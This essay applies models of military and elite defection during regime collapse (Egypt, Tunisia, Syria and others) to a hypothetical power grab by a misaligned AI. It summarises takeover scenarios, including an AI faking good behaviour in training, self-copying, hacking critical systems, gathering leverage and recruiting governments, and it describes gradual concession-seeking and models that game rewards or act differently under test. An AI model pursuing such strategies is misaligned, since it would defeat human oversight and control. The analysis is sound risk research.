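# Where models of defection during regime collapse fail for a misaligned AI challenger

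## Why soldiers and officials abandon a falling regime

In the study of how governments fall, defection means that someone who serves a government withdraws support from it. A soldier who refuses an order to shoot has defected, as has a minister who flees abroad, a general who joins the rebels, or a colonel who keeps his troops in barracks while a crowd takes the palace. The challenger is whoever is trying to replace the people in power. It could be a rebel army, a protest movement, a rival politician or, so far only hypothetically, an AI system.

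Much of the theory concerns elites, meaning the senior officers, officials and others whose cooperation a government needs in order to rule. Some of them defect because they share the challenger's aims. Others bandwagon: they side with whoever they expect to win, for reward or safety, and care little for the cause. Bandwagoning can make a collapse very fast, because each official is watching the rest. Serving a government that everyone else is about to desert is dangerous, and so is deserting one that everyone else will defend. (Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what that person expects the others to do.)

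### Why rulers depend on armed subordinates

A ruler needs soldiers and police to put down a revolt, but a force strong enough to do that is usually strong enough to overthrow him too. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also be disloyal by doing nothing and letting the rebels win.

Both kinds of disloyalty can bring down a regime. In a coup, the regime's own soldiers or officials overthrow it. When a rebellion or uprising succeeds, the regime's forces have failed to stop it. Some of those forces presumably fought hard and lost, which isn't defection, but others chose not to fight.

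*Endgames*, Bou Nassif's book about how six Arab armies responded to the uprisings of 2011, cites a finding that more autocrats lose power to coups than to civil war, popular protest and foreign invasion combined. But according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, the share of ousted autocrats who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%, while coups declined. The share reached a quarter in 2010–2012, though that period is short and includes the Arab uprisings. These figures count the fall of leaders rather than regimes, which can outlive their leaders.

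When a regime is threatened by mass protest, the army's choice is close to decisive. Barany (2013) argues in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* that revolutions seldom succeed unless the regular army supports them or at least stays neutral. Bou Nassif calls it one of the few iron laws in social science that no autocracy gives way to democracy while its armed forces stay cohesive and loyal. He contrasts Iran in 1979, where the military gave way and the revolution won, with Tiananmen Square in 1989, where the protesters lost despite huge crowds and a divided ruling elite. Barany's inclusion of neutrality suggests that a challenger may succeed without the army's active help, as long as the army does not resist.

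Armies abandon their commander-in-chief partly because the two have different things to lose. Bou Nassif reports that only 20% of deposed autocrats avoid punishment; the others face exile, prison, death or suicide. Officers can often expect much milder treatment. Paine argues that competent militaries frequently survive a change of regime intact, which gives them little reason to fight for the ruler. He makes an exception for radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime's elite, because a competent army does stay loyal against those.

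Rulers try to protect themselves, mostly against coups. They keep the army small and badly equipped, set its factions against each other, or build up a police force to balance it. Bou Nassif argues that measures that stop a plot among officers may not help against mass protest. An army that has been losing money and status to the police for twenty years has little reason to rescue the ruler responsible.

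### Egypt and Tunisia in 2011

Many accounts of the Arab uprisings focus on the armies of Egypt and Tunisia, arguing that each did not save its ruler because it judged that it could survive his fall. This explanation fits Egypt well but Tunisia rather badly.

On 31 January 2011, as crowds demanded that President Hosni Mubarak leave, the Egyptian army called the people's demands legitimate and promised not to use force against them (full text in BBC, *Egyptian army statement vowing not to use force*, 2011). *Army endorses Egyptians' right to protest* (Nakhoul and Williams, 2011) suggested at the time that the generals might be keener to keep a 60-year-old system of army-backed government than to prolong the rule of its 82-year-old head. Mubarak fell on 11 February and the army took charge. The next day it pledged to hand power to elected civilians eventually (Michael and Hubbard, *Egypt army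 commits to power transfer, Israel peace*, 2011). Elected officials were still struggling with the generals' council for control of the country eighteen months later, when Sayigh published *Above the State* (2012).

Amy Austin Holmes and Kevin Koehler argue in Good Authority that none of this was defection, because the generals removed Mubarak to save the regime and went on protecting him and his family afterwards. They are right if defection means only leaving the regime for the opposition. But if it includes any withdrawal of support from the existing government, the Egyptian army did defect, and Holmes and Koehler give the same reason that the standard account needs, which is that the officers expected to keep their position without him. Egypt was not an isolated case. In *Revolutions and the Military*, Koehler and Albrecht studied coups that followed mass uprisings against non-democratic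 regimes and found that they form a distinct type, in which the military leadership steps in to preserve the regime's authoritarian structure.

Tunisia is the awkward case because its army may not have defected. Wolf (2024), in *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse*, examined recorded phone calls, interviews and written testimony and concluded that the army supported President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali until the very end. The army even killed some protesters. In the familiar account, Ben Ali fled after General Rachid Ammar refused his order to fire on protesters, but Ammar himself testified that he never received such an order.

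The mutiny came from the police and the National Guard. The political scientist Sharan Grewal reconstructs it in New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*. A blogger, Yassine Ayari, says he invented the story of Ammar's refusal. Newspapers repeated it, and many in the police came to believe that the army would not back them. Junior soldiers made the rumor more credible by letting crowds attack police stations. On 14 January Samir Tarhouni, who led the police's anti-terrorism brigade, went to the airport with 11 men and seized 28 of Ben Ali's in-laws, and his group soon grew to 170. Ben Ali left for Saudi Arabia that evening, expecting to return once the unrest had calmed.

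The Tunisian army is poor evidence for the standard pattern. The police are better evidence, since by Grewal's account they were looking for a way to survive the revolution even if Ben Ali did not. But that account rests partly on what Tarhouni said afterwards, when he had every reason to present himself well. Wolf puts more weight on error, arguing that a security official defected because he wrongly thought Ben Ali was at the airport to flee. Bou Nassif's iron law also needs a small change. Tunisia's army leadership stayed loyal and the ruler still fell, so the law can hold only if "armed forces" includes everyone who carries a gun for the state.

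### A bid for power by a misaligned AI

All of these challengers were human. Some AI researchers worry about a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The word "misaligned" has several technical senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) connects takeover with the sense in which the fear is that a system will conceal its real objective until humans can no longer interfere. A little misalignment would not lead to takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Nobody wanted the system to have that goal, but it would give the system little reason to overthrow anyone. For misalignment to lead to a seizure of power, the system has to treat human loss of control as much less bad than it should,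 or value something else so highly that the gain outweighs the loss.

The usual argument for expecting an AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to acquire it whatever its goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to make this argument precise and finds at least some truth in it. But he finds that it often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. The argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, as in a takeover. Tarsney is nevertheless unsure how much weight the overall case for catastrophe deserves.

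A bid for power would be an attempt by such a system to take control from humans against their wishes. In one scenario that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews, a model fakes good behavior during training, earns people's trust, and seizes power after they deploy it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how an AI might do this by copying itself across the internet, breaking into critical systems, stealing sensitive information to bargain with, or persuading people. They also quote a scenario in which an AI seeks supporters, as a challenger to a regime would, by sending its source code to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world.

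Humans could also lose control without any AI trying to seize power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people handing over one consequential decision after another because automated systems seem more capable. People remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence. No officer in that scenario has to choose between two sides, so theories of defection hardly apply.

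Researchers take the possibility of an AI bid for power seriously but disagree widely about how likely it is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, which is a much weaker claim than that such an AI would win. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and cautions that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In February, AI systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By October, Rendall and colleagues could cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get reward, and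 leading models that can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior.

None of this amounts to a bid for power, and no AI system has yet made one. There is no case like Cairo in 2011 to study, and no testimony from a general who defected to an AI. Conclusions about defection to an AI therefore have to come from the models. We can take an explanation that works for human challengers, change what it assumes about the challenger, and see which parts still hold.

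### Five assumptions about the challenger

Explanations drawn from cases like Egypt more or less take for granted five things about the challenger, though not every model relies on all five.

1. Defectors have a future under the challenger. Their post-transition fate, meaning what a member of the old regime can expect after the challenger takes power, is tolerable for at least some of them. Egypt's generals expected to carry on, and they did.

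2. Defectors can identify with the challenger, whether as fellow believers, members of the same ethnic group or just fellow citizens. A retired Tunisian general told Grewal that the army of 2011 "would not shoot other Tunisians."

3. The challenger's promises carry some weight. An officer who hears an offer of amnesty or a post in the new government has some reason to think that the new rulers will honor it.

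4. The challenger needs what defectors have. This could be weapons or expertise, or no more than their willingness to hold their fire.

5. Defectors can separate their own fate from that of the side they leave. Tunisia convicted Ben Ali in absentia and prosecuted the in-laws whom Tarhouni had seized at the airport. Tarhouni got to explain his part in it at a press conference.

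## What defectors expect after the old regime falls

Paine built a formal model around the kind of expectation that Egypt's generals had in 2011. One parameter represents what the army can expect under the challenger. An AI challenger might lower its value, and we can use the model to work out how that would affect loyalty.

### The ruler's choice and the army's choice

The ruler moves first, in response to an outsider threat, which in the model means a rebellion or a mass uprising. He chooses between a competent army and a personalist one that fights less well but depends on him. In *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"*, Paine measures personalism by whether the dictator personally controls the security forces, has created loyalist paramilitaries, and promotes officers for loyalty or shared background rather than merit and seniority. Officers promoted that way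 have little future without him, and in the model they get nothing if the outsiders win.

The ruler has to choose without knowing how much the army will value him when the crisis comes. Chance determines that, and then the army decides. It can stay loyal and fight the outsiders, though it may lose. It can defect, and the outsiders then take power for certain because nobody stops them. Or it can stage a coup, after which it has to fight the outsiders on its own behalf.

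The army prefers loyalty to defection when

p × π_sq + (1 − p) × γ × π_trans ≥ π_trans

- p is the probability that the regime survives if the army fights for it.
- π_sq is what the present regime is worth to the army ("sq" is for "status quo").
- π_trans is what the army can expect if it lets the challenger in. This is its post-transition fate, expressed as a number.
- γ (gamma) is the fraction of π_trans that the army still gets if it fights for the old regime first and loses.

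The left side is the expected value of fighting. With probability p the regime survives and the army keeps what it has now. Otherwise the army faces the new rulers as a beaten enemy. The right side is the value of defecting, which is certain. Ruling the country after a successful coup counts as 1, which gives a rough scale for the other values.

The same condition is easier to use in another form:

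π_sq ≥ π_trans × ((1 − γ) / p + γ)

Suppose γ is 0.3, so an army that fights and loses keeps 30% of what it would have had by defecting, and p is 0.2. The bracket then comes to 3.8. If π_trans is 0.5, the army stays loyal only if the present regime is worth at least 1.9 to it, nearly twice what it would be worth to the army to rule the country itself. Few armies can value a regime that much. If π_trans is only 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.19. If π_trans is zero, the army fights for any regime it values at all, because it gives up nothing by fighting.

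The difference between 0.05 and zero can matter, though. If the army's chance of winning also falls to 0.05, the bracket rises to 14.3 and the threshold to 0.715. The table shows the least the present regime must be worth for the army to prefer loyalty to defection, with γ at 0.3 throughout.

| Chance of winning if the army fights (p) | π_trans = 0.5 | π_trans = 0.05 | π_trans = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
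| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.085 | any positive value |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.19 | any positive value |
| 0.05 | 7.15 | 0.715 | any positive value |
| 0.01 | 35.15 | 3.515 | any positive value |

The scale matters less than how life under the challenger compares with life under the present regime. With an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), the army fights if life under the challenger is worth less than about 59% of life under the present regime. This threshold falls to 26% at p = 0.2, 7% at p = 0.05, and 1.4% at p = 0.01. So an army that thinks it will almost certainly lose may give up even if it expects a very poor future under the challenger, as long as it expects to have one.

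The army's prospects under the outsiders also affect which kind of army the ruler should want. Paine assumes that the army's regard for the regime is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. In an example where that maximum is 2 and there are no coups, suppose a competent army has a 20% chance of beating the outsiders and a personalist army has a 10% chance. If the competent army expects a payoff of 0.5 from the outsiders, it stays loyal only 5% of the time and the ruler has a 1% chance of survival, so he is better off with the personalist army. If it expects only 0.05, it stays loyal about 90% of the time and the ruler's chance of survival is 18%, so he should want the competent army. In *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine reaches the same contrast with another version of the model. Against non-revolutionary threats, a personalist army represses more effectively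 because it tries harder, while a strong revolutionary threat encourages the ruler to choose a professional army.

An army that expects a bleak future under the challenger will fight the challenger, but it may overthrow the ruler first. Officers who stage a coup end up holding power with probability α × p, where α is a number below 1 that reflects the extra risk of the coup and shrinks as the outsiders get stronger. When π_trans is zero, the army never defects, but it still stages a coup if it values the ruler at less than α. For example, if α is 0.6, an army that values him at 0.5 would overthrow him.

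This also means the 0.19 above is only the threshold for preferring loyalty to defection. With α at 0.6, the same army would have to value the ruler at about 0.61 before it preferred loyalty to a coup. It would prefer defection to a coup once π_trans rose above roughly 0.16.

### Armies with a future and armies without one

In Paine's account, competent armies often survive a change of regime. New rulers have a practical reason to keep such an army, which is useful against the enemies they usually inherit from the old government. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) point out in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a state's enemies don't go away when its government falls. After Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012, the country still faced a Tuareg rebellion.

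Chad in 1990 is one of Paine's cases. Idriss Déby, a former army chief turned rebel leader according to *Chad's Deby*, broke with President Hissène Habré and fled to Sudan in 1989, taking many soldiers with him. He returned with a rebel force in late 1990. Habré's army collapsed, Habré fled abroad, and the rebels entered the capital unopposed at the start of December.

The men Déby defeated had less to fear from him than one might expect. He had been Habré's chief of staff. Amnesty International's *Empty promises* (1995) reports that suspected perpetrators of human rights violations received immunity, or even promotion, under his presidency. The armed forces also grew, from about 36,000 at the end of Habré's rule to an estimated 50,000 in the early days of Déby's.

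That fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Some of the extra places presumably went to Déby's own fighters, and soldiers in November 1990 could not have known how he would treat them. The army may simply have collapsed. It was also not much like the professional institution Paine has in mind, since Habré had built it around the rebel force that brought him to power. If its soldiers did expect a tolerable future, it was more likely because they knew Déby, who had recently been one of their commanders.

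Iraq in 1991 is a better test, because two parts of the same security apparatus faced the same uprisings. Saddam Hussein had built up both a huge conventional army, which grew from roughly 50,000 in 1968 to almost a million in 1988, and personalist units such as the Republican Guard. After the defeat in Kuwait, retreating soldiers mutinied and joined uprisings that almost toppled the regime. The Republican Guard put them down. Paine, drawing on the political scientist Lisa Blaydes, attributes the Guard's loyalty to fear of how much its members would lose if Hussein fell. They did have more to lose than the conscripts, but they had no doubt also fared better in the war, so their prospects can't be the whole explanation.

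The radical movements that Paine treats as an exception can frighten even officers who owe the ruler nothing in particular. Paine's *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020) gives Malaysia and South Africa as examples of dictatorships that mass threats held together. McMahon and Slantchev note that under apartheid, whites dominated South Africa's military leadership and were the only people allowed in combat roles. A white officer could not count on a similar career under majority rule, however good he was at his job.

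### The older assumption that armies always lose

McMahon and Slantchev's model came seven years before Paine's and treats the army's prospects much more simply. A ruler hires a general and gives him resources. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then whoever is in charge faces a foreign or domestic enemy. If the enemy wins, the general gets a payoff of zero whatever he did earlier (their examples are death and prison). The model doesn't let him defect to the enemy, and he would have no reason to.

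A general in this position has to consider whether he would survive to benefit from a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's example, the status quo is worth 0.25 to the general, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.30. Suppose his army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's own guards a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds four times in five. Against an enemy of strength 1, his army also wins four times in five. Loyalty is then worth 0.2 to him and a coup 0.34, so he attempts the coup. Against an enemy of strength 4, his army wins only half the time. The value of loyalty drops to 0.125, but the value of a coup drops further, to 0.1, so he stays loyal, which McMahon and Slantchev call "circling the wagons".

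They cite two studies that find coups less likely during wars and international crises. We would expect this if they are right, but also if armies at war are too busy to stage coups.

McMahon and Slantchev's model assumes that the army gets nothing after the regime falls, which is plainly wrong for Cairo in 2011. Paine's model improves on theirs largely because it allows for armies that do well, but it includes the older assumption as the special case where π_trans is zero. In that case a competent army has no reason to defect, so it is just as loyal as a personalist one and fights better, and the ruler should always choose it. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler also hires the most competent general available. The two models disagree about human challengers mainly because human challengers so often have something to offer an army, which may not be true of an AI.

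### An AI with no posts to fill

Human challengers need staff after they win. Even a revolution that shoots the old generals has to appoint new ones, and it needs people to collect taxes, guard prisons and run ministries. An officer's competence therefore protects him when one human ruler replaces another, but it would have no value to a victorious AI that could command forces, police a population and administer a country at least as well as people can, because the AI would not need people for these jobs.

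There is a partial human precedent. McMahon and Slantchev discuss an argument by the economists Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni that armies sometimes block a move to democracy because a democratic government would no longer need a well-paid force for repression at home. On this view the army fights for the old order because its line of work is about to disappear. McMahon and Slantchev are not convinced. They answer that a new government can't disband an army overnight, and that fear of a coup gives it a reason to go on paying. If so, an army can keep its place because the new rulers need it or because they are afraid of it. An AI that had already beaten the army and could do its work might have neither reason. (Whether it would honor a promise to keep people on anyway is a separate matter.)

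If π_trans is zero, the results look encouraging for the humans. No army defects, however poor its chances, and the government doesn't have to weaken its forces to keep them loyal. In Paine's model, improving the army's prospects under the challenger never raises the regime's chance of survival, so for a given balance of strength, that chance is highest when the challenger has nothing to offer the army.

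That last condition matters because the balance of strength is not fixed. A very capable AI would lower p, and loyalty can't do much about that. An army that fights to the last against a far stronger challenger may still have only a 1% chance of winning. The ruler in the earlier example had the same chance of survival against a weaker challenger, with a professional army that deserted him 95% of the time.

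Loyalty would be worth much more early on, before the AI was strong. Paine extends the model to preventive repression, where secret police and other agencies try to stop a movement from forming, and finds that those who serve the regime face the same choice. In an AI's case, the equivalent people might be the security staff and engineers who could notice a bid for power and shut it down. If p is 0.9 at that stage and γ is still 0.3, they side with the AI only if they think life under it would be worth more than about 93% of what they have now. Someone who cared mainly about a career would stay loyal if the AI had no posts to offer.

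Paine's data cover authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2015, but an AI might challenge a democracy. The logic probably still applies. If soldiers and officials in a democracy think better of their government than most dictators' subordinates do of theirs, π_sq is higher and loyalty is easier to sustain.

### Would the future really be worth nothing?

One objection is that an AI might win before it could do every job itself. It could be excellent at strategy and software but still depend on people to repair power lines, run hospitals or keep a city calm. It would then have posts to fill for some years, and some officials might reasonably expect to get them.

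Suppose an official with 30 years ahead of him would value a permanent position under the AI at 0.5. If he expects the AI to need him for three years and then leave him with nothing, and he counts every year equally, the offer is worth 0.05. It is also worth 0.05 if one official in ten can expect to stay for good and nobody knows which. As shown earlier, a modest attachment to the present government is enough to outweigh an offer of 0.05 when the chance of winning is 20%, but the government has to be worth 0.715 when the chance is 5%.

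People who care more about the next few years than about the distant future would value a temporary post more highly than this, which makes defection more likely. But an AI that needed electricians and hospital managers would not necessarily need colonels. The objection is therefore strongest for civilian administrators and weakest for the officers whose choice Paine's model describes.

The other objection seems to me harder to answer in the humans' favor, because an officer can have a good future without a job. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, zero stands for death or prison. A retired officer who keeps his house, his family and enough to eat has lost his career but is still far above zero. An AI that controlled a productive economy could keep such people comfortable with a small share of its resources, if its goals gave it any reason to. For most people, staying alive is worth much more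 than 5% of what they have now. If an officer values an idle but safe life under the AI at 0.3, then with a 5% chance of winning the threshold is 4.29, and no plausible attachment to the government will reach it.

Paine finds that potential defectors stay loyal when they expect to receive nothing after the regime falls. Expecting no posts is not enough to produce this loyalty. They must also expect to lose nearly everything else, as in outcomes where everyone dies.

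However, γ matters here as much as π_trans does. The calculation for the idle officer assumed that he would lose 70% of his comfortable future if he fought first. Suppose instead that the AI treated everyone the same afterwards, because it bore no grudges, or because it had no interest in who had done what. Then γ is 1, the bracket comes to 1, and the condition for loyalty shrinks to

π_sq ≥ π_trans

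The chance of winning no longer affects an officer's decision. If he prefers the present government, he should fight for it however bad the odds, because he will get the same retirement if he loses. With π_trans at 0.3, the threshold falls from 4.29 to 0.3.

A future that everyone gets, whether or not they defect, draws people away from the government only if they prefer it to what they have now. Bandwagoning depends on a reward for defecting, so the challenger has to treat those who defected better than those who resisted. Human challengers do this almost automatically, since they have friends to promote and enemies to punish. An AI with no posts to hand out and no desire for revenge might treat both groups the same.

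An AI could still penalize resistance without meaning to, because people who die fighting don't live to benefit from the new regime. If half of those who fight and lose are killed, γ is 0.5 even if the AI treats all survivors alike. With π_trans at 0.3 and p at 0.05, the threshold rises back to 3.15. Defection may therefore depend more on how an AI would fight than on how it would govern.

The officer is also guessing at all these values. He acts on the future he expects, and he could be badly wrong about it. McMahon and Slantchev trace disloyalty to this sort of gap in beliefs. In their account, the ruler thinks the threat is grave and arms the general generously, while the general knows it is small and uses the weapons against the ruler. With an AI, the officers could easily be the ones who are wrong. If they assumed that every new ruler needs an army, because every previous one has, they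 would defect as readily as Egypt's generals did, and would be mistaken.

### One army, one decision

Paine's model treats the army as a single player that decides once. His supplement slightly relaxes the single-player assumption by letting the ruler divide his budget between a competent unit and a personalist one, as Hussein did when oil money allowed. The ruler sends only the unit that suits the threat, so neither unit has to guess what the other will do.

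In practice, an officer's decision may depend mostly on what they expect other officers to do. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* reports research by Gallopin, who finds that defection depends on mutual expectations and signals within the military, and who warns against reading it mainly as a symptom of long-standing grievances. In 2011, Tunisia's police acted on a false belief about the army. In Paine's terms, officers can then no longer treat p as fixed by the balance of strength, because it falls as others leave or as each officer comes to believe that they will. If no one in an army expects anything from the AI, the army has no reason to unravel in this way, but it might if even some members hoped for posts and the rest knew it.

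Treating the army as one player also hides a reason to desert that doesn't depend on hopes for the new regime. The army's choice can change who wins, but a single officer's almost never can. Suppose that 10,000 officers together give the government a 20% chance of survival, and that each contributes equally, adding 0.002 percentage points. If an officer values the present government's survival at 1, his expected gain from fighting is 0.00002, which any noticeable risk of dying outweighs. He may well go home, even though he expects nothing good from the AI and wants the army as a whole to fight. Paine's condition can't account for this, because in the model the army's only risk from fighting is a worse deal if it loses. Governments can use punishment for desertion and other measures to keep officers at their posts, but only while they are still able to enforce them.

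Treating defection as a single decision is an even bigger simplification for an AI than for an uprising. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that their game ends once the army has faced the enemy, and they suggest extending it over several periods. An uprising like Egypt's reached its crisis within a few weeks, and the generals could see that they were choosing. An AI might take power over years, asking for one small concession at a time. An administrator who agrees to let it run the electricity grid keeps his job for now and doesn't think he is choosing between two rulers. He could do the same with the tax system the next year. If he understands only later that there will be no post for him at the end, the value of defecting has fallen to zero, as the model requires for loyalty, but by then p may be close to zero too.

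## Defection without a shared identity

Paine's model represents an army's prospects under the challenger as a number and does not specify who the challenger is, but real soldiers care a good deal about that. According to research on defection, shared identity (a common religion, ethnic group, home region or nationality) has three effects. Soldiers are less willing to fire on people who share their identity, find it easier to trust a challenger who does, and can guess from the challenger's identity how the new rulers will treat them. An AI would have no such identity to share, but this matters more for some of these effects than for others.

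### Firing on one's own people

Barany argues that conscripts are less likely than volunteers to shoot demonstrators, because a fair draft fills the army with a cross-section of society. He lists seven revolts since 2000 in countries with conscript armies, from Serbia to Egypt, and counts them all as successes. The four he lists in countries with professional armies (Burma, Zimbabwe, Iran and Bahrain) all failed. But the list is short and leaves out Syria, where most soldiers were draftees and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for 13 years after the 2011 uprising began.

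Syria's government managed this partly by choosing who did the shooting. The Assads are Alawites, a religious minority of about a tenth of the population. Barany (2013), in *Why Most Syrian Officers Remain Loyal to Assad*, estimates that Alawites made up roughly four-fifths of the officer corps. Perhaps two-thirds of the army's 300,000 troops (estimates of the total differ) were draftees, many of them from the Sunni majority. A report by the intelligence firm Stratfor, quoted in openDemocracy's *Syrian army and its power pyramid*, similarly puts Alawites at 70% of career soldiers.

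*The Syrian Military's "Fervent Support" of Bashar al-Assad*, a book chapter on the first two years of the uprising, describes how commanders used this mixture. In some towns regular units formed an outer cordon while special forces and military intelligence raided the houses, apparently because the regulars sympathized too much with the residents. Commanders kept units they distrusted on base, and soldiers who hesitated to clear the streets risked execution. The defectors were mainly Sunnis. In 2012 most defectors gave one of three reasons for leaving: the regime had lied to them about fighting armed gangs, they did not want to shoot unarmed civilians, or the army had attacked their own home town or province.

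Only the last of these is clearly about identity. A soldier may refuse to shoot unarmed civilians whoever they are. Gallopin emphasizes this refusal in *If a Dictator Rises, Protest, Even Armed Resistance, Won't Work*, arguing that mutinies rarely break out over small demonstrations but reliably do once a government can survive only by killing on a huge scale. Most of Syria's officers stayed even though their government killed on that scale, so identity probably affects whose deaths soldiers will tolerate.

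Neither kind of reluctance would protect an AI if soldiers were ordered to wreck a data center or cut a cable, because they wouldn't have to shoot anybody. The AI would therefore lack a protection that has helped many human uprisings. It would have that protection if stopping it meant killing people, perhaps because the servers stood in a crowded city or because hospitals depended on the same power supply. The soldiers would then hold back to spare those people, even if they felt nothing for the AI.

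### Trusting the other side

The political scientist Julien Morency-Laflamme studied trust between officers and the opposition by comparing the uprisings in Benin (1989–1990) and Togo (1990–1993). The two countries are neighbors and former French colonies, and both had military rulers when mass protests began. Benin's army largely abandoned President Mathieu Kérékou; by one estimate, 90% of its personnel had stopped supporting him by the end. Togo's army remained loyal to President Gnassingbé Eyadéma, who stayed in power.

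Part of the explanation is how each ruler had protected himself against coups. Eyadéma had packed the army with members of his own ethnic group, which gave a core of soldiers a strong stake in his survival. In Benin no single ethnic group dominated, and the ruler played factions off against each other, which left some of them free to deal with the opposition. Morency-Laflamme finds that an alliance also depended on a united and nonviolent opposition, on leaders with social ties to soldiers, and on promises that took the soldiers' interests into account. Togo's opposition did badly on the last of these, as its national conference called for the forced retirement of many senior officers, the arrest of some who were close to Eyadéma, and a complete overhaul of army recruitment.

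The comparison covers only two countries, and they differed in several of these respects at once, so it can't show how much social ties mattered by themselves. A Togolese officer who read the conference's resolutions had reason enough to distrust the opposition, even if he had gone to school with its leaders. Morency-Laflamme's *Weathering the Storm* emphasizes ethnic recruitment, which allowed Eyadéma to use the army against the opposition at critical moments.

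An AI might meet most of these conditions. It could present a united front, avoid open violence and draft promises to suit each officer. But it would lack the social tie, which is useful to an officer partly because it helps him judge whether to trust an opposition leader. If the two have friends in common, he can ask them what the leader is like in private, and they may think less of the leader if he breaks his word. Even if an officer had worked with an AI for years and knew many people who spoke well of it, their experience would be a poor guide to whether it would keep its promises, because it would have had every reason to behave well during that time.

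### Guessing who will be punished

Alawite officers in 2011 could easily guess how a victorious opposition would treat them. According to Barany, Assad's government persuaded Alawites and some smaller minorities that its survival and theirs were the same thing. An Iraqi politician who visited the city of Hama reported a chant that called for sending Alawites to the coffin and Christians to Beirut.

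An Alawite officer can quit the ruling party but can't easily leave his sect. If he expects the new rulers to punish all Alawites, he expects little from them whether or not he defects. In Paine's terms, π_trans is close to zero, and the army fights. This also explains why a ruler might want to make his own supporters afraid of what new rulers would do to them.

The fear turned out to have some basis. In March 2025, three months after Assad fell, fighters loyal to him attacked the new government's forces. UN News' *Syria* (2025) reports United Nations investigators' finding that about 1,400 people, most of them civilians, died in the massacres that followed. In many Alawite villages, gunmen picked out Alawite men and led them away to be shot. Human Rights Watch's *Are you Alawi?* takes its title from the question of identity that decided who was killed. But this is weak evidence about what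 would have happened if officers had changed sides in 2011, because the killings came after fourteen years of war.

Explanations based on sect have trouble explaining why much the same army hardly fought in December 2024. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, suggests that Assad had broken an implicit pact with the Alawites, who lost tens of thousands of men defending him and then watched their living standards collapse. He thinks the senior command may have reached its tipping point when it realized that no foreign ally was coming to help. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad’s Army* reports that soldiers' last salary was worth barely $20 and that more than 30,000 young Alawite men on the coast had evaded conscription. The regime had become less valuable to the Alawites and less likely to win. In Paine's model, that can be enough for defection, even though the Alawites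 had not acquired anything in common with the rebels.

An AI would not belong to an Alawite officer's sect, but it would not belong to a rival sect either. He might even prefer it to Sunni rebels, since it would have no massacre to avenge and no co-religionists to reward. But while he could roughly predict the rebels' behavior from their sect, he would have no comparable way to predict the behavior of an AI that has never held power.

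### The argument from missing ties

The case for thinking that soldiers would be slow to join an AI can be put in five steps.

1. Soldiers defect more readily to a challenger who shares their identity.
2. They do so because shared identity makes them reluctant to fire, gives them grounds for trust, or leads them to expect decent treatment.
3. An AI shares no religion, ethnic group, home town or nationality with any soldier.
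4. Nothing else would have the same effects for an AI.
5. So, other things being equal, soldiers will defect less readily to an AI than to a human challenger of their own kind.

The first premise has decent support. The cases above fit it, and University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* describes a dataset covering 70 years of rulers filling their armies with members of their own group, which makes sense only if they expect those soldiers to be less likely to desert. The second premise is correct but incomplete, because soldiers' reluctance to fire depends on who they would be shooting at, and that need not be the challenger.

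The third premise is literally true, but soldiers respond to how similar a challenger seems to them. An AI could speak to a recruit in his own dialect and talk knowledgeably about his faith and his village. Some people would find this comforting and others sinister. The conclusion also compares an AI only with a challenger who shares the soldier's identity, so an AI might still do better than a human enemy whom the soldier already hates.

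The fourth premise is the doubtful one. People have often served masters with whom they had very little in common.

### Servants with no other protector

Court eunuchs are the classic example of loyalty secured by dependence rather than kinship. Emperors in China and Byzantium trusted them with great power because much of the elite despised them and they could not found families of their own. A nobleman who broke with the emperor had relatives, land and a name to fall back on, while a eunuch who lost the emperor's protection might have nobody.

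Relying on eunuchs was not foolproof. In the late Tang dynasty, eunuchs controlled the palace armies, installed several emperors and killed at least one. Most eunuchs also did not defect to anyone. They served a ruler who already held the palace and whose protection they could see.

Syria is a modern example with better evidence. Carnegie Endowment's *Assad's Officer Ghetto* (2015) argues that accounts of the army's loyalty exaggerate the role of sect. It studies Dahiet al-Assad, a military suburb of Damascus with more than 100,000 residents, where mid-ranking officers could buy homes they could not have afforded elsewhere. Most came from poor rural families, and the rest of the city looked down on them. When Assad's father died in 2000, many sent their families back to their villages until they knew Assad would succeed him. Alawite and Sunni officers distrusted each other, but both had everything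 to lose. By mid-2015, the only officer recorded as leaving the suburb to join the opposition had already retired.

These officers may have been afraid as well as dependent. One Sunni officer hung a large photo of Assad on his balcony after hearing that a colleague had accused him of disloyalty. Even so, the officers' case shows that people can serve a government faithfully for years without feeling much kinship with it or with each other.

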